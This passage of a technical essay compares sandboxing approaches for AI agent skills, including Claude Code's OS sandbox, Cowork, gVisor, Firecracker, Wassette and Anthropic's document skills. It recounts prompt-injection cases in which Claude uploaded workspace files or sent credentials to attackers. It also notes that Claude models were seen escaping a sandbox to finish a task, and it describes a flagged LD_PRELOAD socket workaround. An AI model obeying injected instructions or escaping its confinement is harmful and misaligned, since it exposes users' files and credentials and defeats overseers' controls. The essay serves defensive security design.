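Finally, the model provider's address has to stay reachable. According to Co-do's documentation, files never leave the browser "except for AI model API calls". This is a large exception that the user has to accept, since any text the model reads goes to the provider. An attacker could also use the open address to steal files, as a flaw in Cowork showed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination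 was Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that inspects traffic and relays only requests carrying the session's own token. CSP can't do this, because it checks a request's address but not the key inside. Co-do is harder to attack this way because its built-in operations don't let the model compose network requests, so an attacker would first need to run a script in the page.

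### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork's local virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and file system. It can access only the chosen workspace and a settings folder on the user's computer, and the user's credentials stay outside it. It runs ordinary Linux programs, so the invoice skill's script would work without conversion. But the user needs several gigabytes of additional software and has to wait for an operating system to start. A company's security software also can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine.

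Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. If the bookkeeper kept the invoices in a read-only folder and the spreadsheet in a writable one, a hostile invoice could not damage the other invoices. Co-do does not offer this protection because it uses a single writable folder.

Co-do is stricter in one respect, though, because its agent loop, the part of the harness that passes requests between the model and its tools, stays inside the browser's sandbox. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's agent loop inside the virtual machine, but Cowork was unusable when the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security. However, its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* states that Claude's own file operations and web requests then ran directly on the computer, where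 the application's permission system controlled them. A bug in that system could expose files that the virtual machine would have hidden.

Cowork now runs on Anthropic's servers by default, a change that Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates to July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session has a temporary sandbox, and its traffic must pass through a proxy outside that sandbox. Local sessions remain only for existing desktop deployments. On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, that means tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026.

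| | Co-do | Cowork, local session | Cowork, cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the browser tab | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine | On Anthropic's servers |
| A skill's script | WebAssembly in a worker | Linux virtual machine | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Local files within reach | The selected folder | Connected folders | Connected folders, through the desktop app |
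| Network limit on scripts | Tool runtime and CSP | Filter in the virtual machine | Proxy outside the sandbox |
| Ordinary command-line programs | No | Yes | Yes |

The cloud version protects the bookkeeper's laptop well against a hostile invoice, because an exploit would take over a sandbox that Anthropic destroys at the end of the session. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that Claude must also ask before permanently deleting a file. But the cloud version is less private, because any local file Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. A parser in Co-do could read a confidential contract on the laptop and pass the model only the few figures it needs.

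## Claude Code's sandbox: operating-system limits on commands and network

Co-do can't run the invoice skill's Python script as it stands, because a browser tab can't start ordinary programs. Claude Code can start them, and since October 2025 it has offered a sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict them. The sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, it covers Claude's shell commands and every program those commands start. It works on macOS, on Linux, and in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. On Windows itself, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

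Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses the same operating-system mechanisms but sets some of the limits differently.

### How Linux confines the invoice script

The invoice script's system calls go to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which normally allows whatever the user's account may do. On Linux, Claude Code restricts the script further with bubblewrap, a small open-source program that creates namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that programs usually share, such as the file tree or the network connections.

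When Claude runs the invoice script in the sandbox, this happens:

1. Claude Code takes the command from the model and hands it to bubblewrap instead of running it directly.
2. Bubblewrap creates a new file tree and attaches only the folders that the settings allow, some of them read-only.
3. The command gets its own network namespace, which has no connection to the computer's network.
4. If the user has installed an optional seccomp filter, the kernel also refuses certain system calls. Here the filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on one computer use to exchange messages.
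5. The shell starts inside these limits. It starts Python, and Python opens the invoices.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* documents a locked-down configuration for Claude Code that hides the home directory. A command that tries to open a credentials file there fails with the error "No such file or directory", because the file doesn't exist in the directory tree available to the process.

The seccomp filter acts before any file rule. Apache Magpie found that the kernel refused to create a Unix socket even when the settings allowed access to its path, so programs that sign code through a separate key agent fail. Some document programs have similar problems.

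Child processes inherit all these limits. If an attacker uses a malicious invoice to take over the PDF library, they can still start another program, but that program can access only the same files and has no network access.

Bubblewrap doesn't need administrator rights, because Linux lets ordinary users create namespaces. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that attackers have exploited this feature. Ubuntu now restricts it, so some Ubuntu users must add a security profile for bubblewrap before the sandbox will start.

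### Seatbelt on a Mac

macOS comes with its own sandboxing system, Seatbelt, so Mac users don't have to install anything. Claude Code writes a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel checks the process's system calls against it. A forbidden read usually fails with "Operation not permitted", whereas on Linux the file would seem to be missing.

Mac programs can also request actions from system services, such as opening another application. A sandboxed program could therefore use a service outside the sandbox as a confused deputy, getting it to start a program with the user's full access. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, one channel for such requests, unless the user allows them. Zed permits contact only with the system services that developer tools need, and excludes those that can launch programs, read the clipboard or record audio.

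### A network with one exit

Some tasks need the internet, for example to install a library or look up an exchange rate, so Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox. On Linux, a relay program connects the isolated network namespace to this proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

Claude Code sets environment variables to direct programs to the proxy. Common download tools follow these settings, but most database drivers ignore them, so the drivers can't connect even to a host that the user has allowed. This is inconvenient, but it also means a hostile program can't reach the network by ignoring the proxy.

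The proxy checks the host name in each request against an allowlist, which is empty at first. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, but with a strict allowlist the proxy blocks the request without asking. The proxy also rejects most names that resolve only to the user's own machine, which makes it harder to reach local services through an outside name.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the requested host but not whether the traffic is a harmless download or stolen data. Anthropic warns that code might use an allowed hostname to reach other hosts, and that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data leak.

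For tasks that need a login, Claude Code can give the sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy swaps in the real credential on requests to approved hosts, which requires an experimental setting that lets it decrypt the traffic. A hostile script then can't read the credential, but it can still misuse the account while it runs, because the proxy adds the credential to the script's requests too.

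### Three meanings of "no terminal"

A claim that a skill runs without a terminal can refer to three arrangements, which protect the user to very different degrees.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that denies `Bash` without specifying particular commands removes the shell tool from the model's context. A user who wants to prevent all command execution also has to consider the PowerShell and Monitor tools, which can run commands too.

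Without a shell, Claude can't start the invoice script either. A developer could instead turn the script into a local MCP server with a single operation, such as extracting invoice totals. The model could then no longer compose commands. But Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox, with the user's full access, so an attacker whose invoice exploited the parser would still gain that access.

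Another approach keeps the shell but checks the text of each command against a list. For example, a user might deny every command that begins with `curl`, a program that transfers data. Claude Code recognizes many chained and nested commands, but a shell can start `curl` in several ways, and other programs can also transfer data. Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Apache Magpie calls its own command rules advisory and relies on the network allowlist to stop theft.

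Better text matching wouldn't solve this, because the text only describes how a program starts. The command the bookkeeper wants to allow, `python extract.py invoices`, stays the same if the skill's author adds code that steals passwords or if a malicious invoice exploits a flaw in the PDF library. File rules have the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a rule that denies Claude's file tools access to a file doesn't stop a Python script from opening it.

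The remaining option is confinement, which lets the shell run but restricts everything it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends this for agents that run code, because a harness can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor or control the process it starts.

| Arrangement | What enforces it | What a hijacked invoice script can reach |
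|---|---|---|
| No shell tool | The harness | Everything the user can, if an unconfined server runs the script |
| Command text checked against a list | The harness, before the program starts | Everything the user can |
| Started programs confined | The operating system, while the program runs | Only what the profile allows |

Text rules can also weaken confinement. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows it to run unsandboxed. A bookkeeper who once allowed all Python commands to avoid prompts could therefore have unknowingly allowed the invoice script to run outside the sandbox.

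### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do MCP servers and hooks (commands Claude Code runs automatically at certain events). The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to fetch last month's bank statement. Even if the sandbox hides the statement from every shell command, Claude could still open it with the Read tool, so the harness has to deny that access separately. Path rules work better for the Read tool than for shell commands, because the tool opens only the file at the path it receives and runs no code that might open others.

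Zed applies its network limits to the agent's `fetch` tool as well as the terminal. It also blocks Unix sockets by default, whereas Claude Code on Linux needs the optional filter to block them. But Zed's other tools and its extensions run outside the sandbox too.

By default, sandboxed commands in both products can write mainly to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read most of the disk. The write limit would have kept Cato's ransomware demonstration from encrypting files outside those folders, but it wouldn't keep the invoice script from reading payroll files and SSH keys. Even without network access, the script could print their contents, and Claude Code would pass that output to the model.

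### A profile for the invoice skill

The bookkeeper could get much closer to least privilege by starting Claude Code in a folder called `output` that holds only `totals.xlsx`. The profile would then say, in plain words:

- Don't start Claude Code unless the sandbox works.
- Hide the home directory and attached drives from commands, except for `invoices`, `output`, the skill's own folder and the PDF library.
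- Let commands write to `output` and the temporary folder, and nowhere else.
- Allow no internet hosts, and refuse new ones without asking.
- Remove passwords and tokens from the script's environment variables.
- Block Unix sockets.
- Never run a command outside the sandbox, even if it fails inside.
- Keep Claude's own file tools to the same folders, and remove its web tools.

Claude Code has settings or permission rules for all of this. Python's system files stay readable because the script can't run without them.

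A hostile invoice could still make the skill read the other invoices, falsify the totals or damage the files in `output`. The skill couldn't reach the payroll files or send anything out by itself. The profile still grants access to a whole folder, although a handle to one spreadsheet would be enough.

Claude Code also blocks commands from changing its settings, its installed skills or the shell's startup files, even inside writable folders. This stops a hijacked script from giving itself more access in the next session. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include a project's CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions, so the profile should also deny writes to that file.

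Old approvals can undo parts of the profile. If the bookkeeper permanently allowed Claude's web tool to visit a site, sandboxed commands may contact that site too. Claude Code also combines lists of paths from several settings files, so a folder the bookkeeper made writable for another project stays writable.

Few bookkeepers would write such a profile themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. For a narrow skill that rarely changes, the skill's author or an IT department could write the profile once. If they disable unsandboxed retries in it and supply it when Claude Code starts, Claude Code ignores settings in a project folder that would loosen the sandbox.

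### One sandbox for several skills

Claude Code applies one sandbox configuration to the whole session. Subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task, use it too.

Suppose the bookkeeper adds a skill that sorts bank statements and another that gets exchange rates from a website. The first needs a folder and no network access, while the second needs one website and none of the bookkeeper's files. If both run in the same session as the invoice skill, the sandbox has to permit everything that any of the three needs, and every script gets all of that access. A hijacked invoice script could then read the bank statements and contact the website, a combination of access that none of the skills needs. Whether it could steal the statements would depend on what the website accepts.

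When the user approves a new host in Claude Code, access to that host normally stays open for the rest of the session, so each approval adds to the hosts that commands can reach. NVIDIA recommends asking again each time, because an attacker can reuse an approval given for a legitimate purpose. Zed lets the user approve a request once, for the current conversation or permanently.

Claude Code has a narrower option in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Claude can attach a list of hosts to a single command, and if the reviewer approves, only that command may contact them. This limits how long a host can be reached, but it doesn't narrow file access. It also relies on Claude to list the right hosts and on the second model to judge the list correctly.

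*AST06 — Weak Isolation*, an entry in the security organization OWASP's list of the main risks in agent skills, recommends running each skill in its own namespace. To do that, the harness must identify which skill each command belongs to. The command line doesn't show this, because Claude writes it after reading the instructions of every skill in use. The harness could instead offer a separate tool for each skill's script and run that script under its own sandbox profile.

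Each skill would also need its own temporary folder and credentials. Skills couldn't share a writable folder that programs are run from, because one skill could put code there that another would run with different access. Someone would also have to write a profile for every skill, since the skill standard has no fields for specifying which files or hosts a skill can access.

Developers can already build part of this with the software behind Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic publishes as a separate package. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the package can wrap a single MCP server or other program. The invoice parser could run as a server with its own settings file, while Claude has no shell. The package will not start if a developer specifies a settings file that is missing or invalid. It is still a research preview, and its configuration format may change.

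### Permission prompts and mandatory controls

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Claude Code prompts less often because it can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic counted the prompts, and its employees' work may not resemble a bookkeeper's. The figure also doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

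Fewer prompts may still improve security, because users don't examine most of them closely. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and that people paid less attention as they saw more of them.

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model could have stopped this, by hiding the credentials or blocking the connection, because the instruction came from the user and didn't look suspicious.

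NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, treats the following controls as mandatory:

- block network connections except to known, trusted destinations
- block writes outside the project folder
- block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

Claude Code's sandbox does most of this by default, but only for shell commands. NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the project folder, confining every part of the agent, and supplying only the credentials a task requires. For the invoice skill, the limit on reading should also be mandatory, because anything its script prints goes to the model.

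### What stronger isolation costs

Code sandboxed with Bubblewrap or Seatbelt still runs on the computer's own kernel, so an attacker may be able to escape by exploiting a kernel bug. Containers, which package a program with its own files and namespaces, have the same weakness.

gVisor puts another layer in between. It handles most system calls in a separate program, so an attacker must first break gVisor and then has only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs on claude.ai. A virtual machine goes further and has a kernel of its own. Firecracker makes very small virtual machines by leaving out most simulated hardware.

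Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares the costs, though it doesn't describe how anyone measured them:

| Boundary | Kernel | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox software | Shared | Very low |
| Container | Shared | Low |
| gVisor | Mostly separated by gVisor | About 0% for pure computation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10–200 times slower |
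| Firecracker virtual machine | Its own | Starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |

This overhead is small for the invoice skill. Starting a new Firecracker machine for each of 200 invoices would take at most 25 seconds in total, and a single machine could process the whole batch instead. Loading Python and the PDF library would take additional time. gVisor might slow that loading, since Python opens many small files when it starts, but it should slow text extraction less because that is mostly computation. NVIDIA notes that virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

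A virtual machine's setup is a bigger obstacle than its speed. A bookkeeper can turn on Claude Code's sandbox with one command, while a virtual machine needs its own operating system and a way to exchange files with the host computer. A virtual machine isn't necessarily safer than gVisor, because an attacker may find bugs in the software that simulates its hardware.

### Openings in the boundary

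A profile that tightly restricts files and networks can still let a script escape through a local socket. The standard example is the socket for Docker, a program that manages containers. Docker can start containers with access to almost any file on the computer, so a sandboxed script that can send it commands effectively controls the machine. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users may be tempted to allow access to the socket or exempt those commands from the sandbox.

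Configuration errors can disable the sandbox. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, and Zed may do the same with a warning in the command's output. This matters even when nobody is attacking, because Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

Settings can also come from an attacker. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, the project's settings defined a hook, which ran outside the sandbox as soon as Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the material.

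Even a correct profile depends on the software that applies it. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that an early version of Anthropic's sandbox package failed to enforce its network limits when the list of allowed hosts was empty. The invoice skill should have an empty list, so the strictest setting could have given it open network access. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

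The bookkeeper can test for such failures by asking Claude to run a harmless command that the profile should block, such as one that creates an empty file in the home directory. Claude has to run the command because commands that users type into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

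## Anthropic's PDF and Office skills with and without a network

The invoice skill only reads PDFs and fills in a table. Anthropic's document skills also create, edit and convert files, so they are a harder test of how much confinement limits a skill. The four skills are `pdf`, `docx` for Word, `xlsx` for Excel and `pptx` for PowerPoint. According to Anthropic's *Skills*, the introduction to their public repository, these skills power Claude's document features, though Claude's products may behave differently from the published versions.

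### What the skills call

| Skill | Libraries | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|
| `pdf` | pypdf, pdfplumber, reportlab, pdf2image, pytesseract | pdftotext, pdfimages, qpdf, pdftk |
| `docx` | docx (JavaScript) | pandoc, LibreOffice, pdftoppm, git, gcc |
| `xlsx` | openpyxl, pandas, markitdown | LibreOffice, gcc |
| `pptx` | pptxgenjs (JavaScript), markitdown | LibreOffice, pdftoppm, gcc |

The instructions in Anthropic's *PDF* skill rely mostly on Python libraries. Claude can extract text and tables with pdfplumber, and merge or split files with pypdf, without starting any program besides Python. The two libraries for scanned pages do start other programs. pdf2image runs pdftoppm to turn pages into images, and pytesseract runs Tesseract to recognize the text in them. If a sandbox stops Python from starting other programs, Claude can still read an ordinary invoice but not a scanned one.

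The Office skills depend more on outside programs. A `.docx` file is a ZIP archive of XML files. With Anthropic's *Docx* skill, Claude either reads the file with pandoc, a document converter, or unpacks it, edits the XML and repacks it. To check a new document's layout, Claude converts it to PDF with LibreOffice, a free office suite, then makes an image of each page with pdftoppm and looks at the images.

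The skills contain no finished program for creating Word and PowerPoint files, so Claude writes and runs a new script for each document. A tool server with one fixed operation would suit the invoice parser, but it can't replace the shell here because Claude has to run code that nobody has reviewed. The harness has to confine that code.

None of the tools in the table needs a remote service for this work. The skills need the network only to install missing software, which Anthropic tries to avoid. According to the copy of `xlsx` on Smithery, a skill marketplace, its Python libraries are preinstalled and Claude should run an installer only if a library fails to load.

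Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* puts the Office skills in a category that needs no external tools. That is fair for Anthropic's own containers, which already have the tools installed, but not for the bookkeeper's laptop.

### The same skills in three places

The Claude API's container has no network, so a skill can use only the software that is already there. This is enough for the four ready-made skills Anthropic offers on the API. A developer whose own skill needs another Python library could put a copy in the skill's folder. But Anthropic limits an uploaded skill to 30 MB, which is enough for a small library but far too little for LibreOffice.

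Developers also have to upload each input file through Anthropic's Files API, refer to it in the request, and later use an ID to download the result. The skill cannot access the folder that the input came from. However, the documents leave the developer's computer, and Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangements don't cover skills, so Anthropic keeps execution data under its standard policy.

The Claude app also runs skills in a container, but there how much network access they have depends on the settings. Willison had the app package its copies of the four skills as a ZIP file and found that they use libraries preinstalled in Claude's containers. These skills should therefore work almost as well with the network off. The main limitation is that Claude can't install additional libraries.

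In Claude Code, a user can install all four skills with one command, but the command doesn't install the programs the skills call. skills.sh's *docx*, a repackaged version of Anthropic's Word skill, lists the docx library, LibreOffice, pandoc and pdftoppm as requirements. On Windows, the agent should report a missing program and stop.

| | Claude API container | Claude app | Claude Code on a laptop |
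|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None | Depends on settings | The user's own, unless sandboxed |
| Files within reach | Uploaded files | Files in the app's container | Everything the user can read, unless sandboxed |
| Reading PDFs | Works | Works | Works once the libraries are installed |
| Converting Office files | Works with the installed LibreOffice | Works with the installed LibreOffice | Works once the user installs LibreOffice |
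| Adding software during a run | Impossible | Depends on settings | Possible with network access |

Installing the software takes much more access than using it. Snyk's *docx* (2026), a security company's audit, warns about a Word skill whose instructions install LibreOffice and pandoc with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. An agent that follows them can change the whole computer, even if its task is only to read a letter. It would be safer for the bookkeeper or an IT department to install the programs once by hand, then run the skill without network access or administrator rights.

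Installing packages in advance also protects against later changes to them. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from January 2026 in which researchers at SafeDep wrote a harmless script that named a library without specifying a version. An attacker could then publish a malicious version of that library, and the next run would download it even though the skill's own files had not changed.

Anthropic's `pdf` skill has a mild form of this weakness. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *pdf* (2026), an audit published on the skills.sh marketplace, found that the skill's documentation recommends installing several packages without version numbers. The auditors lowered the finding's severity because Anthropic is a trusted organization, which is a weak reason because Anthropic doesn't maintain the packages.

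### Why LibreOffice is hard to confine

The skills use LibreOffice to convert old Word files, accept tracked changes, recalculate spreadsheets and render slides. They run it without a window, but it is still designed to run with the access a desktop program normally has.

LibreOffice starts other processes. On Linux, the `soffice` command runs a launcher, which then starts the main program. A sandbox that permits only a single process would block this, but Claude Code's sandbox allows it.

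LibreOffice also needs a profile, a writable settings folder that it normally keeps in the user's home directory. Anthropic's script for accepting tracked changes instead creates a temporary profile in `/tmp`, writes a macro into it, and starts LibreOffice with that profile, according to ClawHub's review of a copy of the script. The sandbox must therefore allow writing to a temporary folder and running a macro from it, which is acceptable if the folder is private and is deleted afterwards.

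The third requirement causes the most trouble. LibreOffice opens a Unix socket when it starts so that a second launch can pass its document to the copy already running. A script that converts one file doesn't need the socket, but LibreOffice opens it anyway. Some sandboxes block the creation of Unix sockets because a process can use them to connect to programs outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's repository includes a workaround, which Gen Agent Trust Hub's *docx* (2026) confirms in a September 2026 audit. The code is readable in Tessl's *gyan/pptx*, a copy of the PowerPoint skill, and works like this:

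1. A Python script tries to create a Unix socket. If it succeeds, it starts LibreOffice normally.
2. If it fails, the script writes a short C program to the temporary folder and compiles it into a library with gcc.
3. The script sets `LD_PRELOAD`, an environment variable that makes Linux load this library into LibreOffice ahead of the standard ones.
4. When LibreOffice asks for a Unix socket and the kernel refuses, the library supplies one end of a connected pair instead. Both ends belong to LibreOffice itself.
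5. When LibreOffice closes that socket after the conversion, the library ends the process.

VirusTotal's *Docx Anthropic* (2026), an audit of a copy on ClawHub, calls the script high-risk and says the code appears designed to bypass sandbox restrictions. The workaround doesn't restore the access the sandbox removed, though the suspicion is reasonable at first because malware also compiles code at run time and intercepts system functions. The kernel still blocks ordinary Unix sockets, and LibreOffice gets a substitute that doesn't connect it to any other program. VirusTotal found no sign of data theft and passed the skill.

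The workaround needs a compiler in the sandbox and permission to load newly written code, which a strict profile might not allow. It also needs a sandbox that blocks ordinary Unix sockets but allows connected socket pairs.

`LD_PRELOAD` doesn't work on a Mac, so Mac users may have to choose between using LibreOffice and keeping the restriction. Vaughan (2026), in *Filesystem-Aware Skill Loading and Unix Socket Sandbox Allowlists*, describes a similar choice in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's Mac sandbox treated every connection to a Unix socket as network access, so users of MCP servers that relied on them had to allow network access.

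The workaround also adds a small risk. It stores the compiled library under a predictable name in the shared temporary folder, and if a file with that name already exists, it uses it without checking it. ClawHub warns that another program could put its own code there for LibreOffice to load. This matters little between skills in the same sandbox, which already have the same access, but it would matter if each skill had its own sandbox and they all shared `/tmp`.

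A harness could avoid the workaround by running LibreOffice in a separate sandbox with its own network namespace and a file tree that contains none of the host's sockets. The harness could then allow Unix sockets, since LibreOffice would have nothing outside the sandbox to connect to. A broker would copy one document in and one converted document out.

The invoice skill can avoid LibreOffice. The `xlsx` skill needs it to calculate formulas, because openpyxl saves a formula without its result, and most programs that preview or read the file find an empty value. Excel calculates the formulas itself when the bookkeeper opens the file. If another program has to read `totals.xlsx` first, the script can add up the invoices in Python and write the sum as a plain number.

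### Network and shell needs of published skills

Anthropic's skills might be unusually self-contained, so it helps to look at other authors' skills too. A skill may not need the network at all, or it may need it only for installation, for an optional service, or for a service it can't work without. Similarly, a skill may need shell access to run outside programs only during installation, for some tasks, or for its main work.

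| Skill | Network | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's `pdf` | Installation only | Optional for digital PDFs, essential for scans |
| Anthropic's `docx`, `xlsx`, `pptx` | Installation only | Essential |
| `pdf` by hmbown | None listed | Optional for text, used for changing files |
| `pdf` by practicalswan | None listed | Essential for page images |
| Office Toolkit, reading PDFs | Installation only | Installation, and starting the script |
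| sophnet `docx` | Optional service, plus installation | Essential |

The entries for hmbown and practicalswan come from Gen Agent Trust Hub audits on skills.sh. The hmbown audit lists text extraction with pdftotext and pdfplumber, and shell commands such as qpdf for changing files. The practicalswan audit lists pdftoppm for page images and specialized libraries for extracting content. Neither list includes network access. The skills may still use it, and blocking the network would be a quick way to check.

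ClawHub's *Office Toolkit* installs its Python packages from a list and then reads a PDF with a single script. Once the packages are installed, a harness could read PDFs by running that script directly, without a shell.

The sophnet skill uses the network for a task that doesn't need it. It creates or edits a Word file on the user's computer, then uploads the finished file and replies with a web address. According to skills.sh's *sophnet docx*, it returns the local file path instead if the user has no API key for the upload service. A user who wants to keep contracts private could block the network and also remove the key, since the documented fallback covers a missing key, not a failed connection.

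None of these skills depends on an online service to process a document. A skill that sent every scan to a commercial text-recognition service would need a different design. Six or so skills are too few to estimate how common such skills are.

In the shell column, "essential" mostly means that a skill has to start a few known programs. A harness can do this without a shell, for example by running pdftoppm on one file with fixed options. Skills such as Anthropic's `docx` and `pptx` are exceptions, because Claude writes new code for each task.

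A harness can't rely on skills to declare these programs. ClawHub's reviewers found that the listing for *Xlsx Anthropic*, another repackaged skill, declares no programs, although its instructions require LibreOffice and its code calls gcc. They called this under-declared but not clearly malicious.

Audit ratings are also inconclusive. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated Anthropic's `docx` skill safe but rated a repackaged skill with the same socket workaround medium risk. Its ratings may reflect who published a skill as well as what its code can do, though what the code can do matters more to someone opening a supplier's file.

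### Parser flaws in honest skills

Python avoids most of the memory errors that can affect a C++ parser such as PDFium, but Python document libraries have other kinds of flaws, including three disclosed in 2025.

The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2025-64512, was in pdfminer.six, the library that pdfplumber uses to read PDFs. A malicious PDF could make the library load a data file from a location the attacker chose, and loading that file could run the attacker's code. The maintainers released a fix in November 2025. Before that, a skill that extracted text with pdfplumber, as Anthropic's does, could have run hostile code even if the skill itself contained none.

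This attack needs a second file somewhere the parser can read. If the invoice script can read the whole `invoices` folder, a supplier might get both files into it by attaching them to one email. Giving the script only one PDF at a time makes the attack much harder.

Mammoth, a library that converts Word files to HTML, had a flaw (CVE-2025-11849) that an attacker could exploit without running any code. A Word file can refer to a picture stored elsewhere. An attacker could point that reference at another file on the computer, and Mammoth would copy that file's contents into the converted document. Markitdown uses Mammoth for Word files, but Anthropic's `docx` skill reads them with pandoc. If a sandbox had contained only the Word file, Mammoth would have had no private files to copy.

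The third flaw, CVE-2025-55197, let a specially made PDF use up the computer's memory as soon as pypdf read it. Limits on file and network access don't prevent this, so a sandbox for document parsers also needs limits on memory and running time.

Anthropic's `docx` skill guards against a related trick. A Word file is a ZIP archive, which can contain symbolic links to other files. If a hostile Word file contained a link to a private document, Claude might unpack the file, edit the text, and pack the private document's contents into the result. The skill therefore has a command that deletes all links after unpacking, with a comment that Word files from outside parties are untrusted. This works only if Claude runs the command every time. If the sandbox contains only the Word file, the link can't reach a private document even if Claude skips the command.

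However, a container that can't install packages also can't download a patched version of pdfminer.six, so its operator has to rebuild it promptly after each patch. The bookkeeper's laptop will also miss patches if nobody updates the libraries after the first installation.

### Copies in place of folders

In the Claude API, Anthropic's document skills work on uploaded copies and never access the project folder. This seems to weaken Li and colleagues' claim that strict isolation is incompatible with document skills that need broad file access.

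Copies of the user's files are enough for most of what these skills do. Extracting text requires one file, and merging requires several, which the user already has to specify. The `docx` skill saves its edits to a new file, so it doesn't need write access to the original. The bookkeeper can check the new version before replacing the old one, which also protects the original if Claude makes a mistake.

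Documents that depend on other documents are an exception. An Excel workbook can take values from a second workbook by referring to its location on disk. Anthropic warns in the `xlsx` skill that the second file is rarely present, so the last values stored in the first workbook are the only ones available. If Claude saves the first workbook with openpyxl, those values are lost. When LibreOffice then recalculates, it can't find the second file and deletes the links. The skill's script does not recalculate in that situation unless Claude overrides it. A harness could check for these links before the run and ask the user whether to include the other workbook.

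Searches are harder because nobody can pick out the right files in advance. If a user asks which contracts in a project contain a penalty clause, the skill has to read all of them. This supports Li and colleagues' point, but broad file access conflicts with only one of the sandbox's limits. The search can still run on a read-only copy of the folder, without network access. A hijacked parser could read every contract but couldn't change the originals or send anything out itself.

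Li and colleagues similarly suggest matching the level of isolation to the access a skill declares. Their claim of incompatibility therefore applies much more to one strict sandbox for every skill than to a sandbox that fits the task.

Copying adds work because the harness has to collect the files, return the results and delete the copies, which may contain confidential data. It also has to decide how many documents share a sandbox. The Claude API creates a new container unless the developer asks to reuse an earlier one, which may still hold files from earlier requests. If 200 invoices from different suppliers go into the same container, an exploit in one PDF could read the other 199 and falsify any total. If the harness runs the parser separately on each invoice and adds the rows to `totals.xlsx` itself, an exploit can falsify only the row for its own invoice.

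## Wassette: tools that can call only what they are given

A parser that receives one invoice and returns one row works almost entirely in its own memory, so it doesn't need to open files or use most of what an operating system offers. WebAssembly can run a program without giving it that access. Engineers designed the format so that browsers could run compiled code from the web, and Co-do uses it in a browser tab. Desktop programs can run it too, but they need a runtime, the software that loads and executes WebAssembly, such as the widely used Wasmtime.

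Microsoft released Wassette in August 2025 to run agent tools in Wasmtime. Wassette is a local MCP server, so it works with Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other agents that support MCP. It loads components, which are packaged WebAssembly programs with typed interfaces, and offers their functions to the agent as tools. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) demonstrates this with a user asking Copilot to load a component from an online registry. According to Microsoft's *Core Concepts*, Wassette doesn't support MCP's reusable prompts, so a skill's written instructions would stay in SKILL.md and only its script would become a component.

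The project is still young. As of June 2026, its newest release was version 0.4.0, from 4 February. GitPedia's *Wassette*, an automatic copy of the project's page, warns that the software is "not production ready yet", although Microsoft uses it, according to the company's documentation.

### Why a missing function can't be called

An ordinary program opens a network connection with a system call, using a machine-code instruction that passes control to the kernel. An attacker who takes over the program can use the same instruction. The sandbox in Claude Code relies on the kernel to refuse the request.

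WebAssembly has no such instruction. Its code can calculate, read and write its own memory, and call functions. To affect anything else, it must call a function supplied by the host, the program that runs it. Starting a WebAssembly program involves these steps:

1. The runtime reads the program's imports, a list of the outside functions it expects, with the types of their inputs and outputs.
2. The runtime checks that the code is valid and that the host supplies every import. If one is missing, the program doesn't start.
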